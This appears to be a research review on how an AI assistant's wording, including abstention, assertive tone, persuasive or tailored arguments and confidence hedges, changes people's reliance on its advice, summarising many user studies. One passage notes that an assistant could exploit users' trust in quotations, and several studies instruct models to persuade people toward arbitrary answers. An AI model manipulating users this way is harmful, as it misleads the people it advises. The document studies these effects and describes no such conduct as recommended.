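*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI's occasional refusals to answer change how people respond to its later advice. The 455 participants made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card or an investment. Each decision had two good options and two or three bad ones. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's message and could then change their choice. They received no feedback.

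One group got advice every time. The other group was told beforehand that the AI would give advice only when it judged that its advice would help. In two randomly chosen decisions from the third through the sixth, this group saw only "No advice available". On the last two decisions, both groups got advice under the same rules. The AI always recommended a good option that the participant had not chosen, and the researchers measured how often people switched to it.

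The study also compared people who saw themselves as experts with everyone else. The experts were the 115 people who scored in the top 30% on a questionnaire about their own financial skill, so "expert" here refers to how they rated themselves, not to their qualifications.

| | Advice every time | Advice sometimes withheld |
|---|---|---|
| People who saw themselves as experts | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

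Withholding some advice made self-described experts more likely to accept later advice. Everyone else became slightly less likely to accept it, but that decrease could be due to chance. The difference between the two effects was statistically significant. The accuracy of people's first answers did not predict how they responded when advice was withheld, which suggests that their response depended on how expert they felt.

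Abstention seems to have kept experts from becoming less willing to accept the AI's advice. Among experts whose first answer was wrong, acceptance fell from 57% to 41% over the experiment when the AI always gave advice. When it sometimes withheld advice, acceptance rose from 61% to 67%, though the increase could be due to chance.

Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to mental effort. People who are confident in their own judgement have to reconcile it with every recommendation, and a refusal spares them that work. Experts did report less effort when the AI sometimes withheld advice (2.1 out of 5, compared with 2.6), while everyone else reported the same amount either way. But the researchers estimate that reduced effort raised experts' acceptance by only about 2 percentage points, out of a total difference of 15, which leaves most of the effect unexplained.

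The group that always got advice may have found some of it annoying. In place of the two refusals, the AI twice recommended that this group switch to the other good option, even if they had already chosen well. The researchers found no sign that experts who disagreed with the AI more often accepted less of its advice later, but the study had few experts.

The experiment also can't show whether refusals help people tell right advice from wrong, because all the advice was good. In an exploratory analysis, refusals improved experts' final accuracy relative to everyone else's, but if the AI had made mistakes, the same increase in acceptance might have led to more errors. The refusals were also random, so they gave no information about where the AI was weak. Users could learn about an AI's expertise from refusals that matched its real weaknesses, as they can from hedges, but inexperienced users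 would then get no help with the questions it refused.

Users of a real system were divided about such refusals. *Learning from AVA* (2026) describes an assistant for research on policy and development that declines to answer when it lacks evidence. One user called "I don't know" half of the answer, and some took it as a cue to rephrase the question. Another said that if the assistant declined repeatedly, they would just use Google. A third suggested replacing "I don't know about this" with "I am still learning about this". The new wording sounds friendlier, but it may lead users to expect an answer later when the evidence doesn't exist.

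## Assertive and persuasive explanations

Suppose an assistant identifies a bird in a photograph as a Nashville warbler. "This is clearly a Nashville warbler" has an assertive tone but gives no reason. "Any keen birder would know it at once, because every detail fits" is a persuasive argument, but it could apply to any bird. "It has a white ring around its eye, which a yellow warbler lacks" is informative, because the user can look for the ring in the photograph.

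Real explanations usually mix tone, persuasion and information. For example, an assistant that calls the ring "unmistakable" adds assertiveness to a useful fact. Researchers who try to vary one of the three often change the others as well.

An assertive tone can help people tell right answers from wrong ones only if the assistant sounds more assertive when it is right. Persuasive arguments can help only if wrong answers are harder to argue for, and language models argue for wrong answers quite well. The information in an explanation can help whenever people can use it to test the answer.

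### Explanations for right and wrong answers

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues looked at eight earlier studies in which people worked with an AI that explained its advice. The people and the AI together did not beat the AI alone in any of them, though many researchers had once expected almost any explanation to help. In one study, people judged 51% of hotel reviews correctly by themselves and 75% with the AI, which scored 87% on its own. When an AI is that much better than its users, a rise in their accuracy doesn't show that they can tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

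Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people were. The AI was right on 84% of the beer and book reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and its confidence as a percentage, and found out after each question whether their own decision was correct. Some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, this was usually highlighted words that supported the AI's answer. For the LSAT questions, it was an argument of one or two sentences.

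No program at the time could write good enough arguments, so one of the researchers wrote them. The researcher condensed explanations from a preparation book for the correct answers and invented equally short arguments in the same tone for the incorrect ones. Readers could therefore distinguish good arguments from bad ones only by their logic.

The explanations did not make people significantly more accurate on any of the three question sets. On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% with highlighted words as well. On both the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, the explanations helped people when the AI was right and hurt them when it was wrong, so the effects roughly cancelled out. On the book reviews, the explanations raised accuracy by about 5% even when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes there without help,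 which may have taught them not to be swayed by its explanations.

The researchers also tried having the system explain its second choice as well as its first when its confidence was below a threshold. People then agreed with its unsure answers less often, but they didn't get more answers right. On the reviews, the AI was still right in 18 of the 25 cases where it was less confident, so someone who became more sceptical of all 25 answers would be doubting 18 right answers and only 7 wrong ones.

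People liked these two-sided explanations, especially when a human expert had written them. Although people who saw the expert-written version were no more accurate on the LSAT questions than people who saw only the AI's confidence, more of them found the AI's help useful (63% compared with 45%).

### Assertive tone

Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested tone separately. (XAI stands for explainable AI.) They asked 136 people to identify 12 birds from photographs, first alone and then with an AI's answer and an explanation. About half saw a written description of the bird's features. The others saw three photographs of similar birds, with a line of text to set the tone.

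Assertive explanations used words such as "definitely" and "clearly", while non-assertive ones used phrases such as "might be" and "appears to be". Neutral explanations used neither. Each person saw four explanations in each tone, two with right advice and two with wrong advice. Tone therefore didn't indicate whether the AI was right, and the best strategy was to ignore it.

The tone of the AI's explanation had no significant effect on how often people switched from a wrong answer to the AI's right one (RAIR), or on how often they kept a right answer when the AI was wrong (RSR). This was true for both written descriptions and photographs (*p* = .58 to .86 across the four tests). The effect of tone also did not depend on whether the explanation was correct.

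The tone didn't vary with the AI's accuracy, so it could not have helped people tell when the AI was right in this experiment. The result also suggests that people react only weakly to words like "definitely". If so, even a tone that perfectly matched the AI's accuracy would help little.

Morrison and colleagues had too little evidence for their conclusion that tone does not affect people's decisions, because few cases in their study could have shown an effect, particularly among non-experts. The reported gains imply that the 28 non-experts who saw written descriptions got only about 21 of their 336 first answers right, or 6%. They therefore had almost no right answers to abandon after reading an assertive explanation. Nearly all the evidence on whether people do this came from the experts, who got nearly half right on their own.

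In an earlier study, *Assertiveness-based Agent Communication for a Personalized Medicine on Medical Imaging Diagnosis*, Calisto and colleagues (2023) gave radiologists explanations of mammograms that varied in assertiveness. According to Morrison and colleagues, the study did find that assertiveness affected trust, and that doctors were more likely to follow advice in their own style of communication. Calisto and colleagues concluded that designers should choose a more or less assertive tone depending on the doctor's experience.

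The two studies don't clearly contradict each other. Calisto and colleagues claim that the best tone depends on the listener's expertise. Morrison and colleagues tested whether the effect of tone depended on the explanation being correct, but report no test of whether it differed between experts and non-experts. If assertive wording attracted one group and put off the other, the average effect could be close to zero. However, Calisto and colleagues did not record what the radiologists thought before they saw the advice, so their study can't separate radiologists who changed their minds from those who would have agreed with the AI anyway.

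When Morrison and colleagues asked the birdwatchers which tone they preferred and when, 31 of the 136 said that it should depend on how confident the AI was in its answer. Ten wanted it to depend on their own confidence or knowledge, but they disagreed about how. One wanted assertive explanations when unsure of the species, while another wanted them only when already confident. These preferences may be sensible, but they are weak evidence of how people respond to tone while making a decision.

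### Correct explanations of wrong answers

The bird experiment also varied whether the explanations were correct. Morrison and colleagues called an explanation correct if it matched the species the AI had named, even if the picture showed a different species. The AI could therefore give the right answer with a wrong explanation, such as saying that a cerulean warbler has a grey head, or the wrong answer with a correct explanation for the species it had named. Each person saw three examples of each combination.

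The researchers proposed a measure called Deception of Reliance (DoR), which combines the differences that the correctness of the explanation makes to RAIR and RSR:

**DoR = √[(RAIR with correct explanations − RAIR with incorrect ones)² + (RSR with correct explanations − RSR with incorrect ones)²]**

DoR is 0 if people respond identically to correct and incorrect explanations. For photographs, it was 0.32 among experts and 0.26 among non-experts, but for written descriptions it was only 0.11 and 0.06.

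Surprisingly, experts were less discerning with correct photographs than with incorrect ones, which the figure of 0.32 doesn't show. With correct photographs, they followed 16 percentage points more of the right advice (a difference that could be due to chance) but 28 points more of the wrong advice, so their discernment was 12 points lower. They kept 57% of their right answers against wrong advice when the photographs were incorrect, but only 29% when they were correct.

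A likely reason is that correct photographs always showed three birds of the same species, while incorrect ones often showed a mixture. Experts seem to have treated three matching birds as a sign that the answer was right, even though all three could belong to the wrong species.

DoR is therefore a poor measure of deception in the ordinary sense. It rises whenever the correctness of an explanation changes people's behaviour, whether or not the change is sensible. It also can't be negative, so random variation will push it above zero even if explanations make no difference. The small values for written descriptions may reflect only this variation.

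Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues (2025) studied the same task in *Imperfections of XAI*, also with 136 people. They found that cognitive style, such as whether someone takes in words or pictures more easily, also affected people's decisions with the different kinds of explanation.

### Persuasive arguments

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested a much stronger change in wording than adding "definitely" to a description. The 320 participants saw a table of facts about a person. Half predicted whether a student would pass a class, and half predicted whether an adult earned more than $108,000 a year. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o also gave a prediction, which was right in roughly 70% of cases.

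One group saw only the prediction, and the other three also saw an explanation. The researchers produced three versions of the explanation by changing the last instruction to the model. The table shows the results and an example of each version's wording for the same student. Each row covers 80 people.

| Explanation | Instruction to the model | Example | Agreement with the AI | People who beat the AI |
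|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 30% |
| Neutral | Explain the prediction | "well-positioned to pass the class" | Higher than with no explanation | 31% |
| Persuasive | Use a persuasive style | "poised for success in their current class" | Higher, but possibly by chance | 23% |
| Extremely persuasive | Use propaganda and logical fallacies | "destined to pass the class" | No clear difference | 24% |

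In the extreme version of the explanations, GPT-4o described one woman as "wielding her four-year college degree like a sword of triumph". People took longer to respond to this version, even though the timer started only once the full text had appeared.

Marusich and colleagues had predicted that more persuasion would increase reliance and lower accuracy, but neither happened. The four groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or in how well people's confidence matched their accuracy. Reliance rose most clearly with the neutral explanations and seemed to fall back with the extreme ones, perhaps because people became suspicious when explanations about a student's homework read like propaganda.

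If people rely more on an AI that is usually right, their accuracy should rise slightly, unless their reliance increases more for its wrong predictions than for its right ones. For example, if the AI is right 70% of the time and people follow 3 percentage points more of its right predictions and 7 percentage points more of its wrong ones, their accuracy doesn't change.

Marusich and colleagues found that explanations increased people's agreement with the AI's wrong predictions at least as much as with its right ones. People were best at telling the two apart when they saw no explanation. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the main results. A smaller share of people beat the AI in the two persuasive groups, but that difference could be due to chance.

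The study didn't record what people would have predicted alone, so it could measure reliance only by how often they agreed with the AI. But people with and without explanations saw the same kinds of cases, so this limitation can't easily explain the difference between the groups.

The neutral explanations had the clearest effect. They were neutral only in tone, because GPT-4o still argued for the AI's prediction in each one, and a calm, one-sided case may be more persuasive than an excited one. For the student, GPT-4o listed the good signs, such as regular attendance and no failed classes, and dismissed the student's middling family relationships as no hindrance. The woman with the degree worked only 28 hours a week, which might suggest a lower income, but GPT-4o pointed out that executives often receive bonuses and stock options.

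The explanations contained no new facts about the person, because participants had the same table as the model. The explanations could still have helped participants notice something they had missed, but a list of reasons for one answer mostly draws attention to the facts that support that answer.

The researchers gave the same instructions to the newer models GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 and found that the three versions differed in similar ways, but they didn't test the new explanations on people. Participants also couldn't reply, unlike in the conversations studied by Jones and colleagues, where a model instructed to persuade talked many people out of correct answers.

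### Evidence that people can check

The best evidence in favour of explanations comes from quiz tournaments. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, organised 24 matches that teamed 23 experienced trivia players with 16 AI systems. In one part of the game, the human players agreed on an answer, saw two AI teammates' answers, confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. Different people had built the AI systems, so the explanations varied naturally in style and quality.

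The human players' first answers were right 43% of the time and their final answers 82% of the time. A randomly chosen AI teammate was right 59% of the time, and at least one of the two AI teammates was right 78% of the time. The teams therefore did better than someone who always picked the right AI answer when there was one. The players also kept 98% of their correct first answers.

Players abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when an explanation cited specific clues in the question. In one match, an AI system called Magicarp agreed with the players' answer and was 95% confident. The other AI gave a different answer with 80% confidence, but its explanation cited the text of the question. One player trusted the citation more, and the team switched to the right answer.

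Such an explanation has an advantage over "definitely" or "destined to pass" because the players could check it. They had just heard the question, so they could tell whether it contained the clue and whether the clue fitted the answer. They also knew a lot of trivia, which would help them judge the fit.

Gor and colleagues then measured 57 features of each explanation to see which predicted that the answer was right and which predicted that a team would choose it. The best predictors of a right answer included a language model's ratings of how well the explanation showed an understanding of the question and how coherent its reasoning was. Teams instead tended to choose explanations with quotations and with wording similar to the question's. Only the use of evidence from the question was among the top six predictors of both correctness and teams' choices.

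An assistant could exploit this preference, deliberately or not. A wrong answer can come with an accurate quotation that doesn't support it. If every explanation quoted the question, players would lose whatever they now learn from seeing a quotation and would have to judge whether it was relevant.

The 12% figure also comes from observation, not from an experiment that added or removed the citations. Gor and colleagues acknowledge that better AI systems may write better explanations and that easier questions may have clues that are easier to cite. Players might have switched for those reasons anyway. A researcher who reviewed recordings of the matches found that teams mentioned an explanation as the reason for only 4.4% of their revised answers, far less often than agreement between the AI systems (54.8%) or their own knowledge (35.0%).

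*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* gives somewhat stronger evidence that explanations can improve decisions, though the improvement was modest. In its experiment, 240 people judged whether the asking prices of 16 used cars were reasonable or too high. Each listing had photographs and a table of specifications. The AI, based on GPT-5.1, judged 75% of the cars correctly. Some people saw only its overall verdict, while others also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications. Half of each group also saw explanations in ordinary language.

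Explanations raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points on average. The table shows how often people followed the AI with and without explanations, and the effect of revealing the two separate verdicts when they agreed.

| What people saw | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 69.9% | 60.0% | 9.9 points |
| Explanations | 74.6% | 62.3% | 12.3 points |
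| Agreeing verdicts, hidden | 70.8% | 62.5% | 8.3 points |
| Agreeing verdicts, revealed | 80.0% | 75.0% | 5.0 points |

The 2.4-point rise in discernment with explanations could easily be due to chance, so accuracy may have risen only because people followed a mostly reliable AI more often. Even the most accurate group, which saw both explanations and separate verdicts, scored 66.9%, below the 75% it would have scored by accepting everything the AI told them.

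Revealing that the two verdicts agreed had a larger effect on people's behaviour. It persuaded them without any argument, for both right and wrong advice. Agreement didn't make the advice more likely to be right, because the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right equally often whether or not the verdicts agreed. People may have treated the verdicts as two independent opinions, although both came from the same model. When the verdicts disagreed, revealing them made almost no difference.

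The car explanations gave the AI's reasons but little way to test them. A buyer can confirm that a car has a scratch or high mileage and still not know how that affects a fair price. In the quiz, people can often check whether an answer fits the clue. This difference in how easily people can check the AI's reasoning may matter more than the style of either explanation. *In Search of Verifiability* similarly argues that explanations help mainly when people can use them to verify the answer.

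### Conversational style and tailored arguments

An assistant can also change its whole manner to suit the user. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, compared this with changing the assistant's arguments. They asked 240 people with some investing experience to rank three drug companies as long-term investments, discuss the ranking with GPT-5.4, and then rank the companies again.

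The researchers assigned the model one of the six possible rankings in rotation, and it argued for that ranking throughout. For half of the participants, the model adapted its style to their personality by varying the length, tone and punctuation of its replies and how much it hedged. An extravert, for example, might get exclamation marks and emojis. Separately, for half of the participants, it tied its arguments to details of their lives, such as their job, age, income and values. The facts about the companies and the order of the arguments stayed the same.

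| | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their ranking: style adapted to personality | 40.8% | 53.3% |
| Changed their ranking: arguments tailored to the person | 35.0% | 59.2% |

Tailored arguments clearly changed people's decisions and roughly doubled the odds that they would move further towards the model's ranking. The 12.5-point difference between styles in the first row was no longer significant after correcting for the number of tests, and style had no significant effect on movement towards the model's ranking. Style may still have had a moderate effect, but it seems to have mattered less than the content of the argument.

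People who heard tailored arguments felt more influenced by the model (5.2 out of 7) than the others did (4.5), but they did not rate it as significantly more trustworthy, intelligent or correct. Their decisions changed even though they knew the model had influenced them.

The experiment can't measure discernment, because the researchers deliberately chose companies that people could reasonably rank in any order. But the model's ranking was also arbitrary, so if tailoring makes people more likely to accept it, tailoring presumably works for bad advice too. Unlike facts about the companies, a user's job or income is usually not evidence that one company is a better investment than another.

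### The user's own expertise

People who know a subject well should be harder to persuade with empty wording because they can judge the answer for themselves. Rahman and colleagues compared the 152 participants who described themselves as beginner or intermediate investors with the 88 who described themselves as advanced or expert.

| | Less expert | More expert |
|---|---|---|
| Felt influenced by the model (1–7) | 5.1 | 4.3 |
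| Gain in confidence after the conversation (0–100 scale) | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Changed their ranking | 52.0% | 38.6% |
| Average movement towards the model's ranking (maximum 4) | 1.4 | 1.0 |

Less expert investors felt more influenced and gained more confidence. They also changed their decisions more, but those differences were not significant after correction for multiple tests. The researchers treated the comparison as exploratory, and the investors reported their own expertise. Less expert users are probably easier to influence, but this experiment doesn't establish that.

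Even if less expert people do follow a model's advice more, the wording may not be the reason. Rahman and colleagues found no reliable sign that expertise changed the effect of either conversational style or tailored arguments. Less expert people may be more willing to accept advice in any form, which is often sensible for someone who knows less than the adviser. The more expert investors followed the model less but rated it higher on moral trust, meaning its sincerity and ethics.

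Morrison and colleagues measured expertise by asking people to identify six birds, so their results don't depend on how expert participants thought they were. Experts kept their correct answers more often than non-experts did when the advice was wrong. Experts' accuracy rose from 48% to 57% with written descriptions and from 46% to 55% with photographs. Both final scores were higher than the AI's 50%, so the experts and the AI achieved complementary team performance.

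Non-experts improved far more, from 6% to 46% with descriptions and from 8% to 43% with photographs, but they did not beat the AI. They were also more vulnerable to bad explanations, with an accuracy of 49% when the photographs were correct and 37% when they were incorrect. Since they got so few answers right on their own, most of this drop must have come from rejecting correct advice because the explanation looked wrong. A non-expert who notices that three photographs don't match has found a real flaw, but that flaw is weak evidence of whether the AI named the right bird.

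Experts can also misjudge when to rely on an AI. Three matching photographs of the wrong species badly misled the bird experts. In the quiz tournaments, the strongest teams tended to ignore right answers from the AI, while weak teams accepted too many wrong ones. Teams of middling skill struck the best balance, although there were only nine teams in all. When one AI teammate agreed with a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt the other AI teammate's right answer 64.5% of the time. Gor and colleagues report that skilled teams were particularly prone to this.

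## Matching the wording to the assistant's real expertise

The hedges in Kim and colleagues' experiment and the tones in Morrison and colleagues' experiment did not depend on whether the assistant was right. An assistant could instead use embracing language on topics where it is an expert and distancing language on other topics.

Suppose a user and an assistant disagree on 100 two-option questions. The assistant is right on 80% of the 50 questions within its expertise and on 30% of the other 50. The user follows 70% of advice worded in embracing language and 40% of advice worded in distancing language.

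Within its expertise, the assistant is right 40 times and the user 10 times. If the assistant uses embracing language there, the user follows 70% of its right advice, which gives 28 right answers, and rejects 30% of its wrong advice, which gives 3 more. The same arithmetic gives the rest of the table.

| How the assistant words its reasons | Correct within its expertise (of 50) | Correct outside it (of 50) | Total |
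|---|---|---|---|
| Matched: embracing within its expertise, distancing outside it | 31 | 27 | 58 |
| Embracing throughout | 31 | 21 | 52 |
| Distancing throughout | 22 | 27 | 49 |
| Reversed: distancing within its expertise, embracing outside it | 22 | 21 | 43 |

The user would get 55 of these answers right by always following the assistant and 45 by never following it. The user scores higher than both only with matched wording, so no other wording produces complementary team performance. The gain is small compared with what is possible, since a user who always followed the assistant within its expertise and never outside it would get 75 right.

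With *e* and *d* again as the shares of embracing and distancing advice that the user follows, matched wording gives

**correct answers = 45 + 30 × *e* − 20 × *d***

The total exceeds 55 only if the user reacts quite strongly. With *e* at 0.6 and *d* at 0.5, for example, it is 53.

The case for matching an assistant's wording to its expertise rests on five premises:

1. The assistant can estimate how accurate it is.
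2. Its wording reflects that estimate.
3. Users read the wording as meant.
4. They rely on the advice more or less accordingly.
5. The user and the assistant together then get more answers right.

### Whether an assistant can estimate its own accuracy

Researchers can often read a language model's confidence from the probabilities it assigns to possible answers. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues did this for GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 on multiple-choice exam questions. They also gave GPT-4o trivia questions, asked it whether its own answer was true, and recorded the probability it gave to "true".

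They then calculated how often a model was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. This figure is called the AUC, and guessing would give 50%. It was about 75% for both models on the exam questions and 78% on the trivia, so the models' confidence was informative but far from perfect.

Matching the wording to expertise may help even if the assistant estimates its expertise imperfectly. If the assistant in the example mistakes a share *x* of each kind of question for the other kind, matched wording gives 58 − 15 × *x* correct answers. This is more than embracing language throughout would give if *x* is below 40%, but more than the assistant would get alone only if *x* is below 20%.

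The main reason for doubt is that current models often give a wrong answer when they could have said that they didn't know. The testing firm Artificial Analysis tracks this with a set of factual questions. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced the benchmark with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists 3,000 for the current version. The firm defines a model's hallucination rate as

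**wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)**

If a model gets 70 of 100 questions right, gets 12 wrong and declines the other 18, it gave wrong answers to 12 of the 30 questions it didn't get right, a rate of 40%.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) found that in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. Among OpenAI's models, the hallucination rate later fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, which the firm tested in September 2026 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). For the November 2026 models, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. In October, the firm removed questions that had become too easy, so the rise from 51% to 59% may not mean that the newer model guesses more.

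Google's models guess much less. Artificial Analysis' results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, lists a rate of 4% for both Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports that Carbon took first place on the benchmark in October.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, but it is not the model that guesses least. Its net score is 67. If that score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, the model answered about 12% of the questions wrong, which is more than half of the 21% it didn't get right.

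A model that declined every question would score 0%, so a low rate doesn't show that a model can distinguish the questions it would answer correctly from those it wouldn't. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest rates at 8%. The rate also doesn't measure how confidently a model words its wrong answers, so it is only indirect evidence of whether the model could match its wording to its accuracy.

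Still, the range from 4% to 59% among leading models suggests that guessing depends heavily on how developers train them. Developers can also make the estimate themselves, rather than relying on the model. For example, they can test an assistant on tax questions with known answers and match its wording on tax to the result. Artificial Analysis already publishes separate scores for six fields, including health and law. Test results are a weaker guide when users ask questions unlike those in the test, and they can't show which answer is wrong.

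### Whether the wording reflects the estimate

Even when a model has a good estimate of its accuracy, its explanations may not convey it. In their first experiment, Steyvers and colleagues showed 122 people the models' ordinary explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be right. Each person judged 40 answers without seeing the model's confidence. Their ratings distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of only 59% or 60%, compared with 75% to 78% for the models' confidence.

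The researchers call this difference the discrimination gap. They also measured a calibration gap, which concerns whether confidence is too high or too low. To calculate it, they grouped answers by confidence and compared the average confidence in each group with the share of right answers:

**calibration error = average difference between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the size of each group**

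Wording that makes people more sceptical of every answer can close the calibration gap without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose someone gives ten answers a 90% chance of being right and ten others a 60% chance, and six in each group are right. The errors are 30 points and 0, so the average calibration error is 15 points. Lowering every estimate to 60% would eliminate that error, but the person's AUC would stay at 50%, which is no better than chance.

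People's calibration error was much larger than the models', mainly because people overestimated the models' accuracy on the exam questions. Steyvers and colleagues suggest two possible causes. Developers train models on people's preferences between answers, and people may prefer long, detailed explanations that are also too convincing. Or a model that has already given an answer may continue with the text that best fits it, much as people think of new reasons for a choice after making it.

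A developer can tell the model how confident to sound. In the second experiment, the researchers had the models write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" of an answer, usually with reasons. This takes an extra step, because the system has to measure the model's confidence before prompting it for the explanation.

Telling a model to sound unsure can also distort the reasons it gives. Researchers asked GPT-3.5 what two carts have in common just after they collide and stick together, and it correctly chose velocity. When told to sound unsure, it wrote that the carts might not be moving in the same direction, which is impossible if they are stuck together. A reader who believed this could reject the right answer. Adding a hedge to the original explanation without changing the rest would avoid this problem.

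### Whether users read the wording as meant

The 179 people in the second experiment saw nine kinds of explanation, combining the three levels of confidence with three lengths. With all three models, people thought an answer was more likely to be right when the explanation used the phrase "somewhat sure" than when it used "not sure", and more likely still when it used "sure".

People were also more confident in an answer when its explanation was longer, but they were no better at telling whether it was right. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while the shortest version had about nine words and gave only the answer and the phrase. Across the three models, people's average AUC was 54% with long explanations and 57% with the phrase alone. A developer who matches the hedges but ignores length could therefore lose some of the benefit, for instance if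 the assistant writes its longest explanations on the subjects it knows least about.

Steyvers and colleagues then estimated the effect of matched wording. From the second experiment, they kept only the responses where the phrase happened to fit the model's confidence, such as "not sure" for an answer in which the model had little confidence. For all three models, both gaps were narrower with these responses than with ordinary explanations. The evidence for a smaller discrimination gap was very strong for the two OpenAI models and moderate for PaLM 2.

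So people don't need training or feedback to benefit from matched phrases, at least in judging which answers are right. But nobody in the experiment used an assistant whose wording always matched its confidence. The trivia game by Zhou and colleagues suggests that constant matching might change how people read the phrases.

### Whether users change their reliance

Someone may judge an answer less likely to be right and still follow it. Zhang and colleagues found that embracing language increased agreement with the assistant, but Marusich and colleagues found no clear increase even with propaganda-style explanations. The reaction to many kinds of wording, *e* − *d* in the example, may be small.

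In the fact-checking study from *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, explanations of the system's uncertainty made no significant difference to people's confidence or stated reliance, which is another reason for caution. Perhaps people needed to know how certain the system was, and explaining where the uncertainty came from added little.

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) asked 400 people to answer two hard LSAT questions and estimate the number of beans in two jars, first alone and then with advice from GPT-4o. Half of the LSAT advice was wrong. One group saw ordinary advice. A second saw the same advice with a reminder to verify it, a third saw it with the less probable words highlighted in red or pink, and a fourth saw advice that argued for an answer without naming it.

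The table covers the LSAT cases in which people initially disagreed with the advice. The last two columns are calculated from the rates that Bo and colleagues report.

| Advice | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
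| With the answer left implicit | 58% | 37% | 21 points |

Highlighting made people follow less of the wrong advice, but apparently also less of the right advice. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio of right to wrong advice that people followed (*p* = .04). This result could easily be due to chance, because Bo and colleagues didn't correct for making several comparisons and found no such improvement on the jars.

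If the effect is real, matching the wording to the assistant's expertise can't explain it, because every answer carried the same disclaimer. The disclaimer may have led people to check the reasoning, as random hedges did in the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues. Across the four groups, people's confidence in their LSAT answers rose more after they made the wrong choice about whether to follow the advice than after they made the right one.

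Bo and colleagues tested highlighting rather than matched wording, and highlighting is a poor substitute. A model may give similar probabilities to two words with the same meaning while giving a high probability to the answer they express, so a word highlighted in red need not indicate a doubtful claim. People seem to respond more usefully to a plain statement about the whole answer, such as the confidence labels Fregosi and colleagues used with logic puzzles.

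### Whether the pair gets more answers right

Steyvers and colleagues also asked people to answer the exam questions themselves after seeing the model's answer. Matched wording did not make people's own answers more accurate, even though it made them better at judging the model's answers. People chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

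Knowing that a model's answer is doubtful may not help someone choose a better one. Suppose the model has a 40% chance of being right on a question with four options. The other three options share the remaining 60%, or 20% each on average. Someone who knows nothing about the subject should still choose the model's answer, however hesitantly it is worded.

Matched wording can therefore raise accuracy only if the user has a better source for the answer when the assistant is unsure. In the example at the start of this section, that source is the user's own knowledge, since the user is right in 70% of the disagreements outside the assistant's expertise. A user without such complementary expertise could search for the answer or ask someone else. However, Steyvers and colleagues told the trivia group not to look answers up, and they asked only the exam group for their own answers.

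The same limit applies to the LSAT questions that Bo and colleagues used. People got 36% right alone and 46% with advice, and their accuracy did not differ significantly across the four kinds of advice. If the person and the assistant had together given the right answer whenever either had it, they would have scored 62%. People could therefore have done better, but they would have needed to recognise their own right answers on questions where they did little better than guess.

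### Adapting explanations to the user's trust

An assistant could also adjust its explanations to how much the user trusts it at that moment. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested this with graduates who answered science questions and doctors who diagnosed fictional patients. Each person worked through 30 cases with a simulated AI that gave an answer and its confidence as a percentage. After each case, they learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

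Working alone, the graduates were right 67% of the time and the doctors 74%. The AI was right 71% of the time, or 64% in a version that overstated its confidence. Most participants therefore knew enough to correct some of the AI's mistakes.

People relied on the AI more when they trusted it more, whether it was right or wrong. Doctors accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% at other times.

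To counteract this, the AI added three or four sentences supporting its answer whenever the user's trust was 4 or lower. When trust was 9 or 10, it gave reasons why it might be wrong. For example, it might say that it believed the patient had bronchitis but that something else was possible. Separate experiments tested the two approaches, and some people saw explanations in every case, regardless of their trust.

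Supporting explanations raised accuracy by 10–19% when trust was low, and counter-explanations raised it by 8–20% when trust was high. Showing explanations every time helped less, and always showing the doctors supporting explanations made them less accurate. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people who are always shown explanations see many misleading ones and stop trusting them.

A repeat of the test used a real language model, Llama 3.1, and 60 people answering science questions. The results cover cases where the person and the model disagreed. The discernment figures come from the sum of the two error rates.

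| | Same kind of advice throughout | Adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice rejected when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong advice accepted when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Discernment when trust was low or high | 16.5 points | 31.8 points |
| Accuracy when trust was low or high | 58.4% | 67.8% |

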